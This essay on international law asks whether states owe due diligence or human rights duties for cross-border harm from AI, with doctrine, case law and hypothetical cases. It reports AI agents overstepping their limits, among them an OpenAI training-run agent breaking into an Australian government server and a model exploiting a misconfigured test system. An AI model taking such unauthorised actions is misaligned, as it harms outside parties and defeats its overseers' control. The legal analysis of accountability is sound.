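**Can the state regulate the company?** In Case A, the United States has legal power over OpenAI. It could, for example, prohibit developers from giving unreleased models open access to the internet during training. It could not realistically have stopped this intrusion once it was under way, because OpenAI itself did not notice it. But a state has control over the source of the harm if it could have set safer conditions for the training run, even if it could not control each act of the AI agent.

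Case C involves two home states with different powers. The health firm's home state could require the firm to test its chatbot on known dangerous combinations of medicines before offering it to patients anywhere. The model company's home state could require general safety tests, but it has no authority over what a foreign health firm builds with the model. It could make the company impose conditions on its customers, but it would struggle to check whether customers abroad followed them.

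Whether the harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how one describes it. No US official could have predicted that an agent looking up spending on skin medicines would enter an Australian government site. It was easier to predict that an agent with internet access would break into something. OpenAI's agents had taken over the German website that spring, though that matters only if US officials knew of it in time. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the US government would find it much harder to say that it was surprised.

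A medical chatbot might obviously give bad advice about medicines, so foreseeability is easy to establish in Case C. The Human Rights Committee also requires the impact to be direct, which is a problem for a claim against the model company's home state because the health firm chose the model, designed the chatbot and decided to offer it to patients. The link to the health firm's home state is more direct, because the whole purpose of the firm's product was to advise patients.

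The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights takes a more generous view of causation. The committee wrote in *General Comment 24* (2017) that a state may be responsible for failing to prevent a company's abuse abroad even if other causes contributed and the state did not foresee the abuse, as long as the abuse was reasonably foreseeable. That would help the patients against both home states, but they would still have to show that reasonable regulation could have prevented their injuries.

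**Are the victims within the state's jurisdiction?** Even if both premises are true, the victims are within the state's jurisdiction only if a legal rule connects the premises to that conclusion. The European Court of Human Rights has refused to adopt such a rule. The Inter-American Court's rule covers environmental damage, and the Human Rights Committee's covers the right to life.

Case A falls outside all of these rules because it has no known individual victim and Services Australia, as a government agency, has no human rights. If the agent had copied patients' records, those patients could have complained about a loss of privacy, but *Wieder* would not have helped them against the United States. A private company copied the files, and the European Convention also does not bind the United States.

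In Case C the patients survived, but they could still invoke the right to life if the combination of medicines put their lives in real danger. If it caused serious injury without endangering life, the right to health fits better.

Pollution is also a better analogy for Case A than for Case C. The people downstream of the factory cannot keep the poison out, and neither can their government. Similarly, nobody in Australia invited OpenAI's agent in. But the chatbot in Case C was on sale in the patients' own country. Their government could have required approval for medical chatbots or banned this one, and it clearly owed the patients human rights protection because they live on its territory. This weakens the case for imposing a further duty on a foreign state, though a poor country with few regulators may have had little chance of protecting its patients.

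An individual victim of a US company would have almost nowhere to take such a claim. The United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, the Convention on the Rights of the Child or the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights. It is a party to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but does not accept individual complaints under it, and has long denied that the Covenant protects people outside US territory. UN bodies can still criticise it. As Kanalan notes, the committee on racial discrimination recommended in 2008 that the United States look for ways to hold its companies accountable for harming indigenous peoples abroad. Such a recommendation may create some political pressure, but it would not compensate victims.

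The patients in Case C may have a narrower claim if the health firm is based in a European state. In *Gray v Germany* (2014), a visiting German doctor accidentally killed a patient in England with an overdose. The European Court examined whether Germany had responded properly to the death, and found that it had. Kanalan suggests that the Court implicitly recognised that a state can owe a duty to people abroad without having effective control over them. This reads a lot into the case, because the doctor was back in Germany and German prosecutors had already brought proceedings there. If the chatbot killed a patient and prosecutors in the health firm's home state opened a case, the patient's family could cite *Gray* to argue that the state must investigate properly, but they could not use *Gray* to show that it should have regulated the chatbot beforehand.

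### Control over a cause and control over a person

The best-known objection to the wider test is that it confuses two kinds of control. Besson explains in *Due Diligence and Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations* that due diligence involves a state, a potential victim and a third party that might cause harm. The state's control over the third party helps to determine what the state could reasonably have done, but it does not show that the victim had a right against that state. The victim has such a right only if the state has effective control over the victim.

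In Case C, the health firm's home state can inspect the firm, fine it and order it to withdraw the chatbot. The state could have used these powers to protect the patients, but having them does not explain why a patient who has never visited that state, paid taxes there or obeyed its laws has a human right to its protection. Besson thinks that treating the mere capacity to harm someone as enough to create human rights duties would dilute the relationship on which human rights depend.

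One could reply that the home state has a legal connection with the victims because it regulates the company. The European Court has sometimes based jurisdiction on a legal proceeding rather than physical power, as it did with Germany's investigation in *Hanan*. Besson answers that in the business cases the legal connection is with the company, not the victim. If the patients sue the health firm in its home state, they acquire a legal connection with that state, which must then give them a fair hearing without discrimination. But this does not create a duty to have regulated the chatbot before it hurt them.

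Besson's objection is persuasive when a state merely fails to regulate a company, but much weaker when the state itself causes the harm. A state whose AI agent switches off a patient's ventilator has used its capacity to harm the patient, whose life depended on what the agent did. Besson notes that effective control usually has to be regular, and sometimes has to resemble government authority, so a single attack might not count. But the European Court found that Russia had jurisdiction when it poisoned Litvinenko in London, although the poisoning hardly resembled an exercise of government authority there.

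Kanalan would reject the objection even for a failure to regulate. In his view, human rights are universally valid, so the duties that come with them cannot depend on jurisdiction. He bases these duties on states' ability to violate human rights beyond their borders and to influence violations by others. This is attractive as a moral position, but in practice it does not settle which state owes the patients what. Many states could influence a large AI company, including those where it has offices, data centres or important customers. His view also leaves the words "within their jurisdiction" with little effect, though the states that wrote the European Convention presumably included them for a reason.

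Besson still thinks home states should regulate companies under their control so that those companies do not harm people elsewhere, but sees this as a responsibility that states share and that individual victims cannot claim as a right. Environmental law contains similar duties, such as the duty to prevent significant harm that the International Court of Justice discussed in its 2025 climate opinion. Under either approach, injured people would again depend on their government to bring a claim. Besson would prefer to make companies directly responsible under international law, but this would need new law.

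### Should courts stop treating these cases as exceptions?

The legal scholar Dalia Palombo thinks the whole extraterritorial approach is the problem. Courts start from the rule that a state owes human rights duties on its own territory, then add exceptions for matters such as military occupation, prisoners, court proceedings and pollution. This made sense when cross-border cases were rare. Now that they are common, the exceptions have become so numerous and inconsistent that the result is hard to predict. It is hard to explain, for example, why a state should have jurisdiction over islanders who suffer from its carbon emissions but not over a family it bombs.

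Palombo suggests that human rights courts look at two alternatives, without proposing a replacement for every case. One is universality, the idea that some wrongs are so serious that a state's duty does not depend on where they happen. Human rights bodies have occasionally reasoned this way about torture and racial discrimination. Universality would be of little use in the AI cases, because careless medical advice is not comparable to torture.

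The more promising alternative is to learn from national courts, which often ask where the defendant is based or where the damage occurred, but not usually whether a state controlled the victim. In 2019, for example, a campaign group won a ruling from the English Court of Appeal that the British government had acted unlawfully when it licensed arms sales to Saudi Arabia without properly assessing whether Saudi forces had already broken the laws of war in Yemen. The court did not have to decide whether civilians in Yemen were within British jurisdiction. A similar group might challenge a licence to export an AI targeting system.

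This approach avoids the problem of jurisdiction, but it makes victims dependent on national law. After the 2019 judgment, the British government reassessed the risk and resumed the licences in 2020. Palombo also cites Mexico's lawsuit in a US court against US gun manufacturers over weapons that reached Mexican criminals. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim in 2025 because a US statute protects gun manufacturers from most such suits. A legislature that wanted to attract AI companies could pass a similar law for them. Human rights law is supposed to provide a standard for judging such a law, but it can't do so for people it doesn't cover.

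Palombo warned that if the European Court turned away climate cases with victims abroad, national courts would have to manage without its guidance. After *Duarte Agostinho*, that warning looks justified. But even a court that stopped calling these cases "extraterritorial" would still have to decide which people in other countries a state must protect, and from what harms.

### Duties to the whole world

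The most serious practical worry is that a state with large AI companies would owe human rights duties to billions of people. Its regulators cannot find out how each chatbot is used in every country, and its voters may reasonably expect them to look after people at home first.

Much of this worry disappears when the state itself does the harm, because the state then only has to refrain from unlawful attacks, as in the example of the pilot over the foreign city. The German court's ruling shows that a constitution can bind a state's own agencies worldwide without obliging the state to provide everything abroad that it provides at home.

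A duty to regulate companies is more demanding, but due diligence requires only reasonable steps, so a state does not breach the duty whenever harm occurs. Supporters of the wider test add that requiring harm to be foreseeable and direct limits the number of claims.

These limits may work less well for AI than for factories. A factory threatens the people downstream, and officials can find out who they are. A general-purpose chatbot may have users in almost every country, and if enough of them ask about their medicines, some will almost certainly get dangerous answers. It is foreseeable that somebody will be hurt, even if no one can say who. A test of foreseeability alone would therefore bring every user within the jurisdiction of the developer's home state.

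A better rule would depend on what the state knew. Suppose regulators in the health firm's home state receive reports that the chatbot approves a dangerous combination of medicines. They order the firm to stop offering the chatbot to patients at home, but let the firm keep offering it abroad with the same fault. The state knows about a specific danger to an identifiable group, has shown that it can act, and has chosen to leave foreign patients exposed. A duty to those patients would be limited and easy to comply with. The Human Rights Committee could probably accept such a claim if the danger was to life, since it found a similar combination of knowledge and ability to help in the shipwreck case. The European Court would have to depart from *Duarte Agostinho* to accept it.

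## The home state's duty to prevent harm from its territory

People injured by a foreign AI company may have no human rights claim against the company's home state, but their own government may still have a claim based on due diligence, the home state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states. This claim concerns what the home state's own officials did or failed to do, such as ignoring a warning or leaving a dangerous activity unregulated. The affected state therefore does not have to show that the company acted for the home state, or that the home state had human rights jurisdiction over the victims.

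Harm alone does not prove that a state breached its duty. Suppose a lab's AI agent cripples a foreign port. The home state has probably done enough if it required labs to confine untested agents and this lab deceived the inspectors. If officials had read several reports of escaping agents and did not act on them, the state probably has not done enough.

### Fumes, mines and pulp mills

Lawyers usually trace the rule to a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s, its sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal declared that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". Canada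 had to pay $78,000, and the smelter had to limit and record its emissions.

*Trail Smelter* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada and the United States had agreed by treaty that the tribunal would set compensation for whatever damage it found. The United States therefore did not have to prove that Canadian officials had been careless.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice applied the rule that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The main issue was whether Albania knew about the mines. The Court never established who had laid them. It held that a state does not necessarily know about everything that happens in its waters, but that a foreign victim, who cannot collect evidence there,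 may rely on inference. Albania had watched the channel closely, and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines. The Court concluded that Albania knew about the mines and should have warned the ships.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent significant damage to another state's environment. The state must both pass rules and enforce them against private operators. Argentina could not prove that the one mill in operation was polluting the river, but the Court declared that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform the two countries' shared river commission before authorising the mills. It ordered no compensation.

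### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission (2001) drew on this case law in a set of draft articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, which are separate from its Articles on State Responsibility of the same year. They are not a treaty. Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. That state must also authorise such activities in advance, have someone assess the risk, notify and consult the states likely to suffer, and warn them without delay in an emergency. Those states cannot veto the activity. (The Commission wrote separate principles in 2006 on compensating victims.)

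"Significant" harm is more than detectable, but it does not have to be serious. The articles also cover a small chance of disaster.

Much of this suits AI. The Commission decided against listing hazardous activities, partly because new technology would date any list and partly because the danger of an activity usually depends on how and where it is carried out. An experimental AI model poses little danger to other countries on an isolated computer, but it poses more if it has internet access and few safeguards.

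Article 1 is the main obstacle, because it limits the articles to activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from economic policy, such as a rise in interest rates that ruins foreign borrowers. The articles probably cover an AI agent that opens the gates of a dam, but it is much less clear that they cover one that copies files from a Medicare server. Case C is also doubtful because the patients' injuries, though physical, resulted from their decision to trust a chatbot's advice.

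A claimant in either case would do better to rely on the customary duty in *Corfu Channel*, which has no such limit.

### The 2025 climate opinion and private companies

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that a state commits a wrongful act when it fails to regulate private businesses' emissions with due diligence. The wrongful act is the state's own failure, so nobody needs to attribute the businesses' conduct to it. The Court was responding to some governments' argument that private businesses produce the emissions and that their conduct is not attributable to any state.

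The Court also said that diligence requires a state to have laws, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them, and to check that the system works. The state must seek the scientific information it needs to judge a risk. It must do more if the possible harm is more likely or more serious, and it may not disregard plausible signs of danger just because the science is uncertain. The Court expects more of a rich state with developed institutions than of a poor one.

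The Court's reasoning about private companies carries over well from emissions to AI agents, because a failure to regulate is the state's own conduct whatever the company makes. The Court supported this part of the opinion with its judgment on the US embassy in Tehran, which had nothing to do with the environment. Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy from the militants even before it adopted the occupation as its own. The Court also cited *Bosnia v Serbia*, a case about genocide, for the idea that a state must do what it reasonably can.

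The Court's demanding climate standard is harder to apply to AI. The Court called it "stringent" because the science is well established and the danger to every state is beyond dispute. It was also interpreting a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, a duty states have affirmed in declarations and treaties for decades. States have no comparable record of agreement on AI, and experts still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

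Writers on AI have nevertheless begun to apply due diligence outside environmental law. In MediaLaws, the legal researcher Francesco Paolo Levantino compares AI companies that violate people's rights abroad with polluters and hackers, and argues that the home state owes due diligence in all three cases. The comparison with hackers needs care because states disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. Levantino's main examples also concern breaches of European Union data protection law, which a foreign government has no general duty to enforce. Opinio Juris' *Military AI and Common Article 1* (2026) argues that states must take reasonable measures throughout the life of a military AI system to prevent violations of the law of war. That argument has a firmer basis because the Geneva Conventions expressly oblige states to "ensure respect" for their rules.

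### Two versions of the duty

*Corfu Channel* supports a narrow duty of due diligence, which requires a state to deal with a harmful operation it knows about, while the environmental cases support a wider duty to regulate a risky activity before it causes harm.

| Element | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or foreseeability | The state knew of the operation, or must have known | The state could foresee the risk, and had to look for information about it |
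| Capacity | It could stop the operation | It could regulate the activity |
| Seriousness | The operation affected another state's rights and had serious consequences | There was a risk of significant harm, judged by its likelihood and size |
| Reasonable measures | Stop the operation | Adopt rules, check compliance and enforce them |
| Notification | Warn of a known danger | Consult beforehand where necessary, and warn promptly in an emergency |

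The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* adopts something close to the narrow version for cyber operations. It accepts that a state may be responsible if it should have known of an operation, but rejects a general duty to take preventive measures.

Case A comes out differently under the two versions, mainly because of what US officials knew in June 2026.

### What could the United States have known?

No public evidence so far shows that US officials knew of the Medicare intrusion while it was happening, or during the weeks when OpenAI knew but had not disclosed it. Inferring that they knew, as in *Corfu Channel*, would be weak because Albania's lookouts could see the channel, whereas US officials had no comparable view of OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI itself took 54 days to discover the intrusion, according to Stone (2026), *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*.

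Stone notes that OpenAI's review also found attempts to break into US government sites. If security staff at a US agency noticed an attempt before June and traced it to OpenAI, the United States knew that the company's agents were attacking websites. Otherwise, Australia would almost certainly lose under the narrow version.

Under the wide version, Australia would only have to show that the United States could foresee this kind of harm. In 2024 OpenAI reported that when a hacking exercise broke down, its o1 model got round the problem by using a badly configured part of the test system. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. A well-informed official could therefore have known by June that agents could break into computers and sometimes exceeded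 the limits of a test.

It was less obvious that an AI agent in a company's own training run would break into a foreign government's website while looking for a statistic. Hashim wrote that this was thought to be the first time an AI agent had hacked into a government system autonomously, which supports the argument that the United States could not easily have foreseen it. The attack on Hugging Face became public only in July, too late to make the June intrusion more foreseeable.

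OpenAI's staff may have known more. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that employees warned months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, and that the company did not heed them. Their knowledge is not automatically the government's. But if the United States had to look for information about the risk, Australia could argue that a regulator with power to question those employees would have heard the same warnings.

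### Was the harm serious enough?

The actual damage was small. According to OpenAI's statement of 28 September, which lists credentials that its first email omitted, the agent did not access patients' records. Australia had to spend public money on the investigation, but Stone found that nobody could say how much staff time it had taken or what other work had to wait. Without such figures, Australia would struggle to show even significant harm, let alone serious consequences.

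The wide version gives Australia a better argument, because under it the duty arises from the risk. OpenAI had given internet access to an experimental model that lacked some of its usual safeguards and could run commands on other people's servers. The model happened to enter a statistics site, but a similar agent looking for the same figure might have interrupted a hospital's booking system.

This argument has limits, because almost any program with internet access could harm someone abroad, and a duty to regulate all of them equally would be unworkable. The likelihood of harm matters as well as its potential severity, and before July the United States had limited evidence about how often such agents escaped their limits. It could have required companies to collect that evidence, though.

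### What US law required

Capacity is the easiest element for Australia to prove. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the United States has ample legal power over it, and the US government has more technical expertise than almost any other. If OpenAI ran the agent on computers in a third country, that country may have had duties too, but the United States could still have regulated the company.

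The United States had done little to regulate AI safety by June 2026. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) recounts that President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in 2023, which the Trump administration revoked, and that California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government, and Congress did not replace that requirement. In late November 2026, *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein 2026) still discussed what individual US states should do unless Congress acted.

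Federal criminal law prohibits hacking and can apply to attacks on foreign computers, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional access without authorisation. It deters a person who sets out to break into a server, but sets no rules for how a company should confine an experimental agent or what it should do on discovering that the agent has broken into something by itself.

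The most relevant law was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which since January 2026 had required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The Act counts in favour of the United States, because international law treats California's conduct as US conduct. But it treats a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers harm from a "catastrophic" risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Medicare intrusion probably fitted neither category. Even if it had fitted one, the Act would have required OpenAI to report it to California rather than to Australia.

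The United States could argue that these measures were reasonable even for the country with the leading AI companies, because due diligence leaves each state to choose its own methods, the technology was changing quickly, and premature rules might have been useless. It could also point to OpenAI's 2024 agreement to let a federal institute test major new models. Australia could reply that the agreement was voluntary, and that no rule required a company to confine an unreleased model or notify the victims of an intrusion.

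The US government's attitude to regulation would not help its defence. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) accuses the administration of deliberately undermining AI regulation at home and abroad. Under the 2025 plan, federal agencies were to consider a US state's AI rules when deciding on some funding. A government may reasonably decide that a particular rule costs too much, but it is harder to defend discouraging others from regulating a risk while offering no substitute for their rules.

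On balance, Australia has a respectable but not a strong argument about preventive measures under the wide version of the duty, because much of the evidence about runaway agents appeared after June. If a similar agent breaks into a foreign hospital in 2027 and the law has not changed, the United States will be in a much weaker position.

### Whose failure was the late notice?

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and told Australia on 10 September. The delay was a failure by the company. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its initial responses "fell short". Stone points out that the company had a sizeable Australian workforce and a lobbying firm with contacts in government, yet sent the news to a general inbox.

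The delay also left Australia at risk. In an email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI said the model could make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". Someone else could have found the same flaw while OpenAI was preparing its account of the incident. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability only on 15 September.

Whether the United States also failed in its duty depends first on what it knew. Albania had to warn the British ships because it knew about the mines. If US officials learned of the intrusion in August and said nothing, Australia would have a good claim even under the narrow version of the duty. If they didn't know, they could not have warned Australia.

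Australia would then have to argue, less directly, that a diligent state would have required companies to report such intrusions. This argument became much stronger in July, when the public learned that agents from two US companies had broken into other organisations. Congress could hardly have passed a law by mid-August, but the administration could have asked the main developers to search their records and tell foreign victims promptly, which would have taken very little effort. If it didn't ask, that failure is Australia's best argument, though the argument depends on accepting the wide version of the duty.

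OpenAI's late email is not itself a breach by the United States. The company and the state can each be at fault for the same delay, but for different reasons.

### Must the claimant show that diligence would have worked?

If a court decides that the United States should have done more, the United States might argue that the agent would have got into the server anyway. It is hard to prove what would have happened if officials had adopted a rule or carried out an inspection.

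In *Bosnia v Serbia*, the International Court of Justice held that a state that failed to use the means reasonably available to it cannot defend the breach itself by arguing that those means would not have been enough. One reason was that several states acting together might have succeeded even if no single state could.

States and scholars disagree more about whether a state can breach its duty if no harm occurs. The Court said in the same judgment that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide is actually committed. But in the climate opinion it wrote that responsibility does not depend on damage, and in *Pulp Mills* it found that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform, although no pollution was proven. The best explanation is that these duties require different things. A state can fail to assess a risk or notify its neighbour even if no harm follows, but it seems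 that a state can fail to prevent an event only if the event happens.

Compensation is where causation matters most, and courts have taken several approaches:

- **The strict test.** Bosnia could get compensation only if the Court was sufficiently certain that Serbia's compliance would in fact have averted the genocide.
- **Reversing the burden.** In its 2022 judgment on reparations in *Congo v Uganda*, the Court made Uganda prove that particular injuries in Ituri, a region it had occupied, did not result from its failure to keep order there.
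- **A real prospect.** The European Court of Human Rights has held it sufficient that the missing measures "could have had a real prospect" of altering the outcome or reducing the harm.

The climate opinion leaves the matter open. The Court refused to presume causation and required a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the injury, but added that other contributing causes do not necessarily excuse the state.

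Unfortunately, under the strict test, a government that inspects nothing may be better placed to dispute causation than one that inspects badly, because it leaves no record of what an inspection would have found. Reversing the burden of proof would correct this, but the Court did so in the case of a state whose army occupied the region where the injuries took place. The United States had nothing like that control over Australia. A court might accept something closer to the European test if the home state held all the evidence, though this would be a development of the law between states.

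In Case A, the result under the strict test depends on which measure was missing. A properly enforced rule against giving unreleased models open internet access would very probably have prevented the intrusion, since the agent could not have reached the Medicare site without that access. If that rule was missing, Australia could claim the full cost of its investigation. A rule requiring notice to victims within 15 days of discovery would not have prevented the intrusion, but Australia would have heard by 26 August instead of 10 September. With a 72-hour limit, it would have heard by 14 August. If only a reporting rule was missing, Australia could claim only for losses that earlier notice would have avoided, and it has not shown that there were any.

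### Is the duty binding in cyberspace?

All of this assumes that due diligence is a legal obligation for cyber operations, a position the United States has not accepted. In 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States, China and Russia agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts in cyberspace, but only as a voluntary norm.

Many governments, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, have since said the duty is binding. The African Union and the European Union each adopted a common position in 2024 that treats due diligence as an obligation. Britain and New Zealand, however, have said they are not persuaded that a specific rule for cyberspace exists, and Israel has said it has not seen enough state practice to create one.

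The sceptics' best evidence is the 2015 text, since states do not usually describe a binding rule as voluntary. They also worry that a country with many data centres could face claims over attacks that merely passed through its networks, and that a strict duty might push governments to monitor everyone's internet traffic.

The other side replies that *Corfu Channel* states a general rule, so nobody needs to prove a special rule for each new technology. This is the better argument, because the sceptical governments accept that international law applies in cyberspace and do not explain well why this rule should not apply there. Their practical worries support a modest standard of diligence rather than no duty at all, since due diligence has never required a state to know everything or stop every attack. But *Corfu Channel* supports the narrow version of the duty much more clearly than the wide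 one, so winning this argument would not be enough for Australia in Case A.

Australia's published position is cautious. In 2017 it said that a state should take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. If the United States learned of the Medicare intrusion only in September, it was not aware of it in time. The intrusion was also not an internationally wrongful act in the usual sense, because a private company carried it out. Australia would have to argue for a broader duty than the one it has described.

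The disagreement affects what Australia could do about a breach. If the duty is binding, Australia can demand that the United States stop the breach and make reparation for the injury, and it may take countermeasures. If the duty is only a voluntary norm, Australia can protest, withdraw from joint projects or take other steps that would be lawful anyway, but it has no right to reparation.

### Are states already obliged to regulate dangerous AI?

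Some scholars think states must regulate the most dangerous AI however the argument about cyberspace is resolved. Druzin and colleagues, who are concerned with human extinction, argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against grave or irreversible harm. They conclude that the principle, combined with the right to life, obliges states to regulate AI now, even though nobody knows how likely extinction is.

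The argument could overcome the usual problem of jurisdiction. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the home state's own population, and the state plainly owes those people protection. It would therefore have a duty to act even if it did not owe human rights duties to the whole world.

The precautionary principle is the weaker part of Druzin and colleagues' argument. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to how much diligence environmental law requires, which falls well short of a separate duty to regulate every uncertain danger. Their argument might be stronger if it relied on the 2001 articles, which cover a low probability of disastrous harm, though they would still have to show that the harm came from AI's physical consequences. Either way, the argument would help Australia little, because the Medicare intrusion threatened nobody's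 life.

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, September 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. An existing duty to prevent harm would make that work easier, because governments could negotiate what diligence requires instead of whether they owe it. But a general duty would not specify when a developer should cut off an agent's internet access or whom to call after an intrusion, so states would still need to agree on such rules.

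### What practice would settle it

Customary law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. A government that quietly asks a foreign company for an apology adds very little to that law. Australia would add more if it told the United States that failing to regulate OpenAI had breached the US duty of due diligence, especially if the United States gave a legal response. So far the Australian government has directed its public complaints at the company, but this is weak evidence against the duty because governments have many reasons not to accuse an ally.

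A judgment would help, but the United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the *Nicaragua* case, so Australia could sue there only if a treaty gave the Court jurisdiction or the United States consented anew. The General Assembly could instead request an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. Even if a binding rule became clear, the United States might claim an exemption as a persistent objector, a state that openly and consistently rejected a customary rule while it was forming. Merely declining to endorse the duty would probably not qualify.

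National legislation may provide better evidence sooner. Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the Australian government's case for introducing an AI safety law in 2027. If that law required Australian developers to notify foreign victims promptly, and the government said that international law obliged it to impose this requirement, other states could cite the law as practice supporting the wide version. Without that explanation, the law would protect foreign victims just as well but would be much weaker evidence of custom.

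## States that host the computers, or help another state

The servers that run an AI system may be in a country with no other connection to it. A foreign company may own them and a foreign government may use them, while the host state's officials know little about what the servers are doing.

Texts on business and human rights use "host state" differently, to mean any country where a foreign company does business. In that sense, the host state in Case C is the patients' own country, because the health firm offers its chatbot there. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, that country must protect people on its territory from abuses by companies, including foreign ones. The duties of a country where only the servers are located are much less settled.

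### What counts as helping

Article 16 of the International Law Commission's Articles makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's internationally wrongful act, on three conditions:

1. The helper knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful.
2. The help contributes significantly to the act, although it need not be essential.
3. The act would also be wrongful if the helper had committed it. If some states banned autonomous weapons by treaty, a state outside the treaty would not breach Article 16 by helping a member to break the ban.

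A state that helps another state is responsible for its help, not for the whole of the other state's act. Article 16 applies only if the other state's act was wrongful. No state is known to have acted wrongfully in Case A or Case C, so Article 16 does not apply to whichever country hosted the servers.

The most disputed question is whether a state is responsible for helping another state if it merely knew about the wrongful act. Article 16 itself requires only knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the helper's officials must have intended to facilitate the act. If that means they must have wanted it to happen, Article 16 would almost never apply, because governments usually help an ally to preserve the alliance and would prefer the ally to obey the law. Several scholars therefore argue that a state intends a result if it is practically certain that its help will bring the result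 about. This seems right, because a government that supplies bombs to an air force it knows will drop them on a hospital can hardly excuse itself by saying it hoped they would be used differently.

The International Court of Justice accepted in *Bosnia v Serbia* that Article 16 is customary law. It also distinguished complicity in genocide, which requires a positive act of help, from failure to prevent genocide, which can consist of doing nothing. If Article 16 generally requires a positive act too, a state that merely lets a private data centre operate may not have given help under that article.

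*Shifting Responsibility on a Spectrum* (2025), an article about Britain's plans to process asylum seekers abroad, recommends Article 16 as an underused way to hold a state responsible when a court cannot establish human rights jurisdiction. Article 16 works for a claim between states, but it is less useful to the families in Case B, because a human rights court without jurisdiction over their complaint can't hear an argument about aid or assistance either.

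### Nicaragua v Germany: what an arms supplier has to know

In March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice over its support for Israel during the war in Gaza. Nicaragua alleged that Germany had authorised military exports to Israel worth more than €326 million in 2023, over ten times the 2022 figure, and must have known how Israel was likely to use them. Germany answered that it assessed the risk before granting licences, and that there was no evidence its equipment had contributed to violations.

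In *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024), the International Court of Justice refused by fifteen votes to one to order Germany to suspend its aid while the case continued. It noted that German officials check each licence for a clear risk that the item would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. It also noted that the value of new licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. According to Germany, 98 per cent of the licences since the war began were for items other than "war weapons".

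The Court did not mention Article 16, but it recalled that under the Genocide Convention a state must act if it is aware, or "should normally have been aware", of a serious risk of genocide. This test is easier to satisfy than Article 16 because a claimant can meet it without proving what any official knew. The Court added that every party to the Geneva Conventions must ensure respect for them, even in a war it is not fighting, and reminded all states of their obligations when they supply arms to a party to a conflict.

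The Court decided only that the circumstances did not call for emergency measures, so its order does not clear Germany of complicity. It also refused Germany's request to drop the case, which was still pending in February 2026.

The order is also an awkward precedent for states that host computers, because the Court relied heavily on Germany's licensing system. Officials examine tank parts before they leave the country, but in most countries nobody in government examines a foreign army's contract for server space. The host state can truthfully say it knew nothing, but it can't point to a careful assessment of the risk.

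### The Ramstein judgment

On 29 August 2012 a US drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed a Muslim cleric, a police officer and three suspected members of al-Qaeda. Two of the cleric's nephews, Ahmed and Khaled bin Ali Jaber, went to court in Germany to try to prevent further strikes. They went there because Ramstein, a US air base in south-west Germany, played a part in the strikes.

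GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), from a University of Bonn project on German practice in international law, explains how pilots in the United States controlled drones over Yemen. The drones typically took off from Djibouti. The pilots' commands travelled by fibre-optic cable to a satellite relay station at Ramstein, which passed them on to the drones. The pilots needed the relay because the curvature of the Earth prevented them from controlling the drones directly.

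The US military told the German defence ministry about the planned station in April 2010 and again in November 2011, and explained that it would help to control armed drones. In December 2011 the ministry replied that it had no objections.

The nephews sued in 2014 and lost in the first court. In 2019 an appeal court in Münster ordered Germany to ensure that the use of Ramstein for strikes in Yemen complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court reversed this in 2020. According to *No responsibility, no consequences*, by ECCHR, a Berlin human rights organisation that supported the nephews, the court thought the government had already taken sufficient diplomatic steps. The nephews then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on 15 July 2025.

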